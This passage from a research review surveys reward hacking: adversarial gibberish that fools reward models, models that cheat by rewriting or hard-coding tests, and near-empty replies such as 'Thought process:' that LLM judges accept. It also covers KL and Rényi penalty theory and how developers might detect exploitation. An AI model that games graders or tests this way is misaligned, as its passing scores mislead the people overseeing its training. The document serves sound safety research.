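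Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly in some cases involving the Skywork model, but not at all between the two Nemotron models. The exploits therefore seem to depend on how each reward model generalized, since a flaw in human preferences would probably affect all three.

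In the synthetic setting, the researchers also measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts an output's true score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary outputs from the base policy, so disagreement was useless as a warning there, but it was −0.70 on the attacking policy's outputs. A developer who tested disagreement only on base policy outputs would have concluded that it didn't work.

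Bukharin and colleagues used the adversarial responses they found to retrain the reward model. They paired each one with a better-than-average ordinary response, labeled the ordinary one as preferred, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. This required no new human labels. They trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies trained on the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The improvement barely showed in the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

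When an attack stops working, any number of exploits may remain. The method cannot find errors that both reward models share, and the researchers report that the inputs it finds are not very diverse. Adding many more than 1,000 of them made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to a few patterns. Still, policies could train usefully for longer, which suggests that some of the repaired errors were related to errors an ordinary policy would have reached.

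### Errors close to ordinary text

Some errors take hardly any search to find. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the examples in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which of two responses is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or extra quotation marks, and renaming variables in code. All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, in some cases falling below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Among the seven conventional reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original examples was no longer the best for 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

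In RewardBench's mathematics examples, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The correct solutions lost reward and the incorrect ones gained it, which suggests that the models had learned to score solutions partly by their format.

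A policy can change its answer format with little surprisal. If the base policy boxes its answer once in a hundred tries, boxing has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, and at β = 0.1 a reward advantage of 0.46 points is enough to make it dominate. Many of the other changes alter the prompt, which a policy cannot do. One of them inserts the preferred answer before the question, along with an instruction to ignore that answer.

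These results provide little evidence about extreme errors. Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher. When Wu and colleagues compared the scores themselves, they first compressed them into the range from 0 to 1, where errors of 5 and 50 points look almost the same. They found that training the reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase partly remedied the loss of accuracy. On the benchmark's harder chat examples, this training reduced the average loss from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. It also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases.

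### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

The highest scores come from Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. (Zhang, Li and colleagues, who developed the Rényi bounds, are a different group.) Like Bukharin and colleagues, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the reward model. But before the reward model scores the attacker's text, a fixed mapping replaces each token with another, which turns ordinary sentences into nonsense. The attacker learns only from the score, so it needs no access to the reward model's internals. Training uses no KL penalty.

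They tried two mappings. One looks up the attacker's token IDs in the reward model's different vocabulary. The other shuffles a shared vocabulary at random. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and they repeated the attack on a sister model built on Qwen3. They trained on 10,000 real user prompts and evaluated eight responses to each of 100 other prompts.

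| Reward model | Input | Mean score | Average lowest to highest of 8 | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | – |
| Llama-based | Random tokens | −3.42 | −4.16 to −2.33 | 0% |
| Llama-based | Different vocabulary | 33.64 | 32.16 to 35.01 | 97.6% |
| Llama-based | Shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 42.78 to 44.54 | 100% |
| Qwen-based | GPT-5 answers | 8.12 | – | – |
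| Qwen-based | Random tokens | −7.94 | −9.05 to −6.87 | 1.0% |
| Qwen-based | Different vocabulary | 16.86 | 15.86 to 17.78 | 97.9% |
| Qwen-based | Shuffled vocabulary | 14.81 | 14.04 to 15.49 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, the shuffled-vocabulary gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26.3 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a labeler would prefer the gibberish. On the Qwen-based model, the leads were 8.7 and 6.7 points, which imply odds of thousands to one and hundreds to one, respectively.

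The responses mix fragments of several languages with code and repeated strings. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The gibberish is worthless, so nearly all of its score is error. If its true utility is close to the score the reward model gives random tokens, the error is about 47 points.

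The Llama-based model gave random tokens low scores, so strangeness alone does not explain these high scores. Before training, shuffled versions of the attacker's ordinary answers averaged even lower, at −18.15, and only 9 of 800 beat GPT-5's answer. Training raised the average by more than 60 points, so the reward model evidently responds to specific patterns that random sampling hardly ever produces.

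The scores also vary unexpectedly with length. Zhang, Huo and colleagues truncated the different-vocabulary responses at 256-token intervals and scored the results. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. Up to 1,792 tokens, every average stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048, the average jumped from about 7 to over 30.

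Zhang, Huo and colleagues conclude that the extreme reward appears only when the model scores a long enough portion of the response. But the attacker was rewarded only for complete responses, so the jump could also come from something particular in the last 256 tokens. Scoring those tokens alone, or after a different opening, would help separate the two explanations.

Either way, this exploit is unlike the repetition loops in the theory, where each repeat adds a little reward. A policy extending this kind of gibberish would gain almost nothing for most of its length, so gradual training would have few steps to reinforce. The result also shows how much a search can miss when it considers only short inputs. The first 256 tokens of these responses score below zero, and the search on Starling used 133. (A search dedicated to short strings might of course find better ones.)

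### A large error is not yet a heavy tail

A score of 43.78 does not prove a heavy tail, even though it is far above the scores of random tokens. For a given prompt, the lowest and highest scores of eight random strings differed by an average of 1.83 points. If the scores are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.64, so 43.78 is about 73 standard deviations above the random average. Under a normal distribution, a score that high has a probability of about e^(−2,700).

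But with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about e^24,000 possible strings of 2,048 tokens. If their scores were exactly normal, about e^21,000 of them would exceed 43.78, and the best would score around 140 points above the average. The attack reached 47 points above the average. This result is therefore compatible with a light tail over all possible strings, because a search with so many strings to choose from can reach scores that look impossible in a sample.

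The trained attacker's outputs don't look heavy-tailed either. For the shuffled vocabulary, the lowest of the eight scores for each prompt averaged 42.78 and the highest 44.54, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 for a given prompt. Heavy-tailed scores would include a few far above the rest, but almost every response here earns nearly the same very high score. Zhang, Huo and colleagues also note that the high average does not depend on a few outliers.

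Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the outputs of an ordinary base policy. On the Llama-based model, the gibberish arguably scores high enough for the scores to count as effectively heavy-tailed. Whether a heavy-tailed distribution also fits the scores depends on how probable the gibberish is under that policy.

Suppose a base policy's scores are normally distributed, with the same mean as GPT-5's answers and a standard deviation of 5 points. About one ordinary response in 14 million would then score above 43.78, a surprisal of 16.4 nats. Gibberish at that score would noticeably thicken the tail only if the base policy produced it about that often. If all such gibberish together had a surprisal of 50 nats, it would increase the probability of a score that high by a few parts in 10¹⁵.

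A single input found by the attack could not establish a heavy tail, even if its surprisal were known. Researchers would need inputs with a range of increasing rewards to see whether surprisal grows more slowly than reward. The attack produces these during training, as reward rises from −18.15 to 43.78. Measuring the surprisal of samples from successive stages under an ordinary chat model would show whether surprisal per point of reward falls.

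### How improbable the finds might be

Among these search studies, only Kwa and colleagues report how probable the inputs they found are under an ordinary base policy. The attacker's own probabilities in Zhang, Huo and colleagues' study can't be used instead, because they describe the text before the mapping. Any probability given for that study's gibberish is therefore an assumption based on other text.

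*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) provides a plausible low figure. In one experiment, responses were rewarded directly for being probable under a reference model. The policy learned to write long, repetitive responses, and their average surprisal fell from 1.50 to 0.68 nats per token. A mixture of languages and code is unlikely to be more predictable than text from a policy trained for predictability, although the mixture's repeated parts might come close. A high figure is about 10 nats per token, the average surprisal of the string that Kwa and colleagues found.

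The table applies both assumptions to a single 2,048-token response. It uses the 26.3-point premium over GPT-5's answers, treating the base policy as about as good as GPT-5.

| Assumed surprisal per token | Surprisal of the response | Takes over only if β is below | Premium needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 nats | about 1,400 nats | 0.019 | 139 points |
| 10 nats | about 20,600 nats | 0.0013 | about 2,060 points |

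Under both assumptions, the gibberish would be far from worthwhile at β = 0.1 but would meet the rough takeover condition at β = 0.001, a commonly used value. A weaker base policy would score lower than GPT-5, which would increase the premium and raise these limits on β.

The table treats the response as a single string, and this probably exaggerates its surprisal. At 1.50 nats per token, an ordinary answer of 2,048 tokens has a surprisal of about 3,100 nats, yet the base policy writes such answers all the time because there are so many of them. For a policy that produces varied outputs, the KL divergence is

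KL(π‖π₀) = (average surprisal of its outputs) − (entropy of π)

where entropy measures how varied the policy's outputs are, in nats. For the base policy itself, the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero. If a policy wrote gibberish with 10 nats of surprisal and 1 nat of entropy per token, its divergence over 2,048 tokens would be about 18,400 nats. With the low figure of 0.68 nats, even half a nat of entropy per token would reduce the divergence from about 1,400 nats to 370, and the limit on β would rise to about 0.07.

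So the missing measurement could change the conclusion for moderate values of β. It would have to include both the log-probability of the inputs the attack found under an ordinary chat model and the variety of those inputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues have since run the same attack with KL and Rényi penalties, which at least tests whether a penalty changes what the attacker learns.

Some of the less striking inputs may be much easier for a policy to produce. Copying a prompt adds little surprisal after the first few words, because each further word is easy to predict. If a base policy repeats the prompt once in 10,000 responses (again an assumption), such copies as a class have a surprisal of 9.2 nats. At β = 0.1, a reward model would need to overrate them by only 0.92 points to offset this surprisal.

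## Training experiments: whether optimization reaches the rare inputs

The takeover condition describes the policy that would score best under a KL penalty. Training moves toward that policy through many small updates, each based on outputs from the current policy, and may stop far short of it. Some researchers have studied this by building a large error into the reward, so that they know what the exploit is. Others have left real flaws in the reward and recorded which ones the policy learns to exploit.

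### Rewards with an artificial tail

Kwa and colleagues included two experiments of the first kind in their 2024 paper. One used no language model. They drew N samples, each the sum of a utility V and an independent error X from chosen distributions, and kept the sample with the highest sum. N ranged from 1 to 65,536. V had a standard deviation of 2 and X usually had a standard deviation of 1, in which case V accounted for four fifths of the variance in the sum before selection.

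With normal errors, the selected sample's V rose steadily with N. In six other combinations, the error was heavy-tailed (lognormal, or a Student t-distribution with three or five degrees of freedom) and V was either normal or t-distributed with ten degrees of freedom. In five of the six, the selected sample's V peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then fell. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, the selected sample's V never rose noticeably above zero.

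The turning point depends on where the two tails cross. If V is normal and the error has three degrees of freedom, a value above 6.3 points is more likely to be error than utility. Utility and error each exceed 6.3 about once in 1,200 draws, so best-of-N begins to select mainly for error at around N = 1,200. In the sixth combination, with ten degrees of freedom for V and five for the error, the tails cross at about 15 points, a value that each exceeds only about once in 330,000 draws. The paper puts the peak for this case near N = 100,000, which is beyond the largest N it reports using. A test of this case that stopped at N = 10,000 would not have shown utility falling.

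In the other experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a real language model, Pythia 1B, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL coefficient during training to keep the divergence near 0.5, limited responses to 256 tokens, and did not clip the rewards.

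Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it used "the" a very high number of times in its responses, and the proxy reward passed one billion. To get that large within 256 tokens, the bonus must grow very steeply with the number of uses, since even 256 cubed is only about 17 million.

This shows that the pattern in the theorems can occur in actual training with a KL penalty. But Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. They also chose an exploit that is unusually easy to find. The policy could reach the extreme outputs in small steps, because ordinary English is full of "the" and each extra one raised the reward.

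### Stretching a reward model's scores

Zhang, Li and colleagues, who proposed Rényi penalties for heavy-tailed rewards, tested them with a similar method. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to follow instructions, then trained it for up to 1,500 steps on scores from a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model that was not used in training also scored the outputs, and the paper calls this score the gold reward.

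The small model's scores looked light-tailed, so the researchers stretched them. They rescaled each score r using the average and spread of scores on the starting policy's outputs, then replaced it with

sign(r) × |r|^κ

for κ = 1, 6, 8 or 10. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, while a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.004. If the original scores have a tail like that of a normal distribution, the tail parameter θ after stretching is 2/κ, so any κ above 2 makes the tail heavy. The stretched scores still rank all responses in the same order.

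They kept the penalty coefficient at 1 and varied the order of the Rényi divergence from 1 (KL) to 10. Every ten steps, they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

| Penalty | Proxy reward as divergence grows | Gold reward as divergence grows |
|---|---|---|
| KL, κ above 1 | Generally keeps rising | Rises, then collapses |
| Rényi, orders 2 to 10 | Rises together with the gold reward | Usually rises, then levels off |

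The proxy and gold rewards did not separate in this way with KL and unstretched scores, so the stretching caused the collapse. It is less clear that heavy tails did.

The training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. In its standard form, the signal for each response is its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

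In a group of G responses, no advantage can exceed (G − 1)/√G, however large the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, so the limit was 1.5. If the four scores are 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2, the advantages without stretching are −1.08, −0.28, 0.04 and 1.32. With stretching at κ = 8, they are −0.51, −0.51, −0.48 and 1.50.

The stretched scores thus make the best response count slightly more and nearly erase the differences among the other three. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to occasional extreme rewards, which they say can dominate the policy updates. If they used the standard normalization, an extreme reward could dominate its own group of four but would have little more influence than the best response to any other prompt. The experiment would then show that a winner-take-all signal makes training under a KL penalty less stable, but not what an unlimited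 reward does.

The comparison between penalties also confounds order with strength. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so a coefficient of 1 penalizes the same policy at least as much at order 2 or 10 as at order 1. A KL penalty (order 1) with a larger coefficient might also have prevented the collapse. Comparing the best results from several coefficients at each order would settle this.

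To confirm that stretching made the tail heavier, the paper reports exponential moments, the averages of e^(λU), for κ = 8. For the run with a KL penalty and λ = −0.4, this average is 1.80 before stretching and 5.77 million after. A negative λ gives the most weight to the lowest rewards, so these figures describe the lower tail, whereas an optimizer exploits the upper one. However, the paper's histograms show the stretched scores spreading in both directions.

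A second test added random noise to the rewards instead of stretching them. The noise had a mean of zero and came from a Weibull distribution, a family that includes heavy-tailed members. Training was stable at all Rényi orders tested, from 2 to 10, but the setup as described has no KL run for comparison. The noise also differs from an exploit, which is an output that the reward model always overrates and that a policy can learn to repeat. A policy gains nothing on average by repeating an output that received a lucky draw.

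### A tail that appears during training

In their last experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues left the scores unaltered and repeated the gibberish attack of Zhang, Huo and colleagues with a penalty added. The target was again Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the attacker, Qwen3-1.7B, on 5,000 user prompts with eight responses per prompt, each limited to 512 tokens. They used the different-vocabulary mapping, and the reward model did not see the prompt.

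They compared KL with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, all with a coefficient of 1. To describe the upper tail, they plotted the exponential moment of the rewards against that of a standard normal distribution. Under KL, the rewards' moment grew faster than the normal distribution's. The Rényi penalties reduced this excess, and order 4 reduced it most. The paper reports these results only as curves, so they can't be compared with the averages from the original attack.

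Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that exploitation can create heavy tails by itself. The plot supports a weaker claim, because a distribution can be heavier-tailed than a normal one and still be light-tailed. For an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean 0, the exponential moment at λ = 0.5 is 1.21, compared with 1.13 for the normal distribution. Even a distribution with only two values, which has no tail, can exceed the normal curve. For example, a policy that has half-learned an exploit might get a high score for 10% of its outputs and the same ordinary score for the rest. After standardizing, the exponential moment of those scores at λ = 1 is 2.65, compared with 1.65 for a normal distribution.

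The rewards also come from the policy during optimization rather than the base policy, so the experiment does not test the condition in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. However, it shows that the choice of penalty affects the distribution that training produces.

An independent reward model also scored the decoded nonsense. Under the KL penalty, its score rose and then fell while the target model's score kept rising. Under the Rényi penalties, the two scores tended to rise together, and the independent score leveled off. This suggests that a stricter penalty slows exploitation of flaws specific to the target model, but it is weak evidence of better responses because the text was meaningless throughout.

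### How a run comes across a rare output

In these experiments, the policy could improve its score almost from the start. An isolated exploit is harder to reach, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. The sampled responses are called rollouts. If the policy produces an exploit with probability p, the chance of at least one sighting in N rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

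Two recent studies give a sense of realistic values of N for small models. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 76,800 rollouts per run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected about 19.3 million rollouts across 325 runs.

| Rollouts | Exploit with probability 1 in 10,000 | Exploit with probability 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.0001% |
| 76,800 | 99.95% | 0.008% |
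| 19.3 million | Practically certain | 1.9% |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would produce the one-in-a-billion exploit most of the time if the exploit scored much more than 2.1 points above ordinary responses. But a run of 76,800 rollouts has only about a one in 13,000 chance of sampling it, unless training first makes it more probable.

Training can reach a rare exploit if intermediate outputs already score better than ordinary ones, as they did with the bonus for "the". Suppose an exploit needs three features, each of which appears independently in one response out of a thousand. If only the combination raises the reward, the exploit is the one-in-a-billion case in the table. If each feature raises the reward by itself, training can make all three common, because a run of 76,800 rollouts contains about 77 examples of each. The combination then appears often.

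### Which exploit a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues tested how many times a rare input must appear in training before optimization exploits it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. The only reward came from a judge, a language model that compares an answer with the correct one and accepts or rejects it. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, including a lone "{" or "Thought process:". They studied 14 families of these answers.

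Only 19 of the base policy's 174,760 responses to candidate training problems belonged to any of the 14 exploit families. When the researchers trained this policy without further preparation against a judge known to be vulnerable, it produced five such responses in 76,800 rollouts, which were too few for it to learn to exploit the judge.

For most runs, they therefore planted the exploits by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them before reinforcement learning. They then measured how often the fine-tuned policy produced each family of exploits and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 rollouts in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded examples per step, which they call exposure.

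In all 12 main runs in which the policy came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the family with the highest exposure. The family the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the family the policy wrote most often came first in only two. Before its use of an exploit rose sharply, the policy had collected 234 to 804 rewarded examples of it. The number of training steps this took was roughly proportional to 1/exposure.

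Both quantities in exposure have counterparts in the takeover condition, but rarity affects discovery much more than it affects takeover. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, making an exploit ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats of surprisal, which 0.23 points of extra reward can offset. In training, the same change makes the exploit take about ten times as long to develop. The unprepared policy would have had an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything. At that rate, collecting 234 rewarded examples would take more than 8,000 steps, but the runs lasted 300.

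No family in the main runs took off if its exposure was below 1.92, meaning that fewer than 0.75% of rollouts were rewarded examples of it. A frequency of 0.75% is a surprisal of only about 5 nats. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy would have used whatever string the judge accepted most reliably, however improbable it was at the start, but the actual runs were far too short to reach rare exploits. Longer runs would reach rarer exploits, but these results are weak evidence of how much rarer, since the researchers tested one small model.

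High exposure was not sufficient either. On easy problems, families with exposures of up to 9.4 never took off. Judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones, so a successful exploit had a smaller advantage relative to its group. On hard problems, that advantage was about 2.6 times as large. This matches the theory for bounded scores, in which an exploit is most dangerous when honest success is rare.

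In four runs with two planted exploits, the judge accepted the less common exploit more often. In three of these runs, the policy adopted the more common exploit first and switched to the other 10 to 130 steps later. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, training reinforces a different response only if the judge accepts it more often than that exploit. How often the base policy produces an exploit therefore matters most early in training. Later, how often the judge accepts it matters more, provided that the policy still occasionally samples the alternative.

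Planting the exploits made them far more common than they naturally were, at about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. To check whether the results depended on this, Lyu and colleagues ran six more runs with only two families, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Before training, they used exposure to predict which exploit would come first, and they were correct in all six runs.

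### How exploits spread

Exposure predicts which of several exploits comes first in a run, but when an exploit takes over also depends on the training setup. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the test trivial. In another, it could see a few test cases and hard-code the expected results. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts used an exploit.

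A policy that exploited more often at the start did not necessarily reach onset earlier. With the same starting policy, onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts per problem could make onset earlier, consistent with the sampling formula. Starting with easy problems also tended to make it earlier, perhaps because honest solutions were too rare later in training to compete with exploits. Repeated runs of the same setup also differed. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that training dynamics matter as well as the reward specification.

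Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same setup. They then used the simulator to choose problem orderings that delayed onset by an average of 97% relative to four simpler orderings.

Unlike the KL formula, the simulator accounts for how rewarding an exploit on one problem can make the policy more likely to use it on others. On one of the problems with the strongest estimated effect, the model wrote code that returned the right answer for three visible examples and 0 for everything else. Such blatant hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the visible tests, but it eventually dominated.

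This weakens the protection that rarity offers. An exploit may have a surprisal of 30 nats on one problem and 7 on another. The policy can find it on the second problem, and the resulting parameter update can make it common everywhere. To estimate whether training will reach an exploit, a developer would need to know its probability on the training prompts where it is most likely, as well as its average probability.

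How readily exploits spread from one problem to another seems to differ between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, which produced less exploitation than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models that learn to exploit one problem tend not to become more likely to exploit others. Deng and colleagues did see exploits spread in models from the same family, possibly because all of their problems shared the same loophole, so a single habit worked on all of them.

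*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variation. Each model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can cheat by editing either. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) happened to cheat. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but the fine-tuning was enough for several of them to learn to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat.

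How a model cheated depended on how it had learned to cheat. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating by itself changed the target number to match an expression it could already compute. This method is close to an honest attempt with one line changed, so it was probably much easier to find by chance.

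Timing also varies when researchers plant biases in the judge instead of the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports widely different onset times for six such biases and links the differences to how entangled each bias is with the task.

### Whether developers would see it coming

If a policy must sample an exploit many times before learning it, someone monitoring the run could notice. A reader made this point in an online discussion of the 2024 theorems, in response to the claim that a policy with rare, extreme exploits could be impossible to distinguish from the base policy. The reader argued that training such a policy would probably have to include some of the extreme outputs. Developers reading a small sample might miss these outputs, the reader said, but if their rewards were high enough to change the policy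 despite their rarity, they should be trivial to catch as outliers.

As an exception, the reader allowed that a model aiming to maximize its reward might work out how the reward function behaves and go straight to an extreme output that had never occurred in training. The reader considered this scenario much more specific and speculative.

Kwa called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but was still concerned about future training methods. These might optimize better, so that a model pursues reward even in situations that did not occur in training. They might also be opaque to people. For example, an agent might learn from situations it simulates internally, without producing a complete sequence of actions that a developer could inspect. Kwa saw no particular sign that the field was moving in that direction.

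The experiments suggest that unbounded scores are easy to notice and fix. In the run with "the", a score of a billion would have been obvious to anyone who plotted the rewards. Once developers notice such scores, they can clip the rewards or remove the outliers.

The reader's argument doesn't apply to pass/fail graders. When a judge accepts a lone "{", the reward is 1, the same as for a correct solution, so the error doesn't stand out in a plot of rewards. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, there were at least 234 such examples before use of an exploit rose sharply, but finding them requires reading the text or checking the answers independently. Lyu and colleagues used detectors written for the 14 known families, and they warn that larger policies may find patterns outside these families.

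Questioning the model during training may also give early warning of exploitation. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score, based on direct probes of the model, that rises about 40 steps before exploitation becomes frequent. When the score was below 0.1, the later rate of exploitation stayed near its minimum. Such probes don't depend on the size of the reward, so they could also be useful with a pass/fail grader.

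Existing experiments show a weaker version of the reader's exception. After Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat on the arithmetic task, the models also showed exploit-like behavior on programming benchmarks they had not trained on. They did not work out a reward function and seek its maximum, but they used exploits in settings where no rollout had contained one. A check limited to the training rewards would not have revealed this.

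## Exploits of judges, verifiers and tests in real training runs

Much current training replaces a reward model's open-ended scores with a pass or a fail. A verifier compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, and a test suite runs the code written for a programming task. When fixed rules can't reliably recognize a correct answer, developers use a language model as the judge. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which describes a training recipe built around such a judge, reports that a strong judge matters most when answers are hard to verify.

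A pass/fail score rules out heavy-tailed error and, in the strict sense, catastrophic Goodhart, because no error can exceed 1. Zhang, Huo and colleagues found gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers by up to 26 points, but with a pass/fail grader it could at most tie with them. A policy can still get a perfect score without doing any of the work, and whether optimization favors this depends on how often the base policy succeeds by doing the work.

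### Correct answers and exploits with the same score

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the base policy's probability ratio between outputs with equal rewards. So if the base policy answers a task correctly with probability p_c and exploits the grader with probability p_x, exploits make up p_x / (p_c + p_x) of the optimal policy's passes, whatever the KL coefficient β. The coefficient affects only how often the policy passes, because the odds of passing grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

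| Correct answers (base policy) | Exploits (base policy) | Exploits as a share of passes | Pass rate at β = 0.1 | Pass rate at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0003% | 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 4% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 2% | 99.8% |

Exploits stay negligible in the first row however strong the optimization, while nearly every pass in the last row is an exploit, even though the exploit itself is no more common than before.

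The calculation applies to each task separately, so averages over a training set can mislead. Suppose 90% of tasks resemble the first row and the other 10%, the hard tasks, resemble the last. Over the whole set, the base policy gives 270,000 correct answers for every exploit. Yet at β = 0.05 the optimal policy exploits the grader in about 10% of its outputs, because it does so on nearly all of the hard tasks.

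The ratio of exploits to correct answers stays fixed only if both have exactly the same average score. A judge that samples its verdicts, or a test suite that sometimes fails at random, gives an output an average score between 0 and 1. If an exploit always passes and a correct answer passes 90% of the time, the odds of the exploit against the correct answer grow by a factor of e^(0.1/β). This factor is only 2.7 at β = 0.1, but it is about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001 it is e^100, which is enough for exploits to take over even in the first row. Correct answers gain in the same way when they pass more reliably than the exploit. When the KL coefficient is very small, a slight difference in reliability can matter more than a large difference in rarity.

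### Judges that accept an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered an exploit of this kind when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used the question and a reference answer to mark each of the policy's responses correct or incorrect. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that usually introduce a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

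The researchers then tested ten near-empty replies on a range of judges and five sets of questions. The replies included a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in three other languages. None of them answers a question, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
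| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last column is more relevant to training, because an optimizer needs only one reply that works. General-Verifier, which its developers fine-tuned to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even though it looks fairly safe on average.

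These replies are close to ordinary text. Many normal solutions begin with "Solution", so most of the surprisal probably comes from stopping after that word. The best available estimate of their base rate comes from the small Qwen model that Lyu and colleagues studied, which gave such replies about once in 9,200 responses (a surprisal of 9.1 nats). If the same rate held on every problem and the judge accepted all such replies, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would give them about 70% of the time on a problem the base policy could not solve. On a problem that the base policy solves 30% of the time, they would make up only about one in 2,800 accepted responses.

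Judges differ in whether harder problems make them easier to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 88% of the empty replies on GSM8K's grade-school problems, 79% on the harder MATH benchmark and 54% on AIME. Claude 4 Sonnet's acceptance rate instead rose with difficulty, from 5% on GSM8K to 26% on MATH and 28% on AIME.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, traces a vulnerability of this kind to judges that solve the question themselves instead of evaluating the response, and notes that larger models do this more. If the judge's own solution matches the reference answer, it may accept the response whatever it contains. This explanation fits the Qwen results, since the judge can solve more of the easy problems. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that acceptance on GSM8K fell from 88% to zero when they removed the question from the Qwen judge's input. Removing the question helped much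 less on a set of general reasoning questions, where acceptance fell only from 62% to 50%. The explanation does not account for Claude's results.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote of five did not reliably help. This lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

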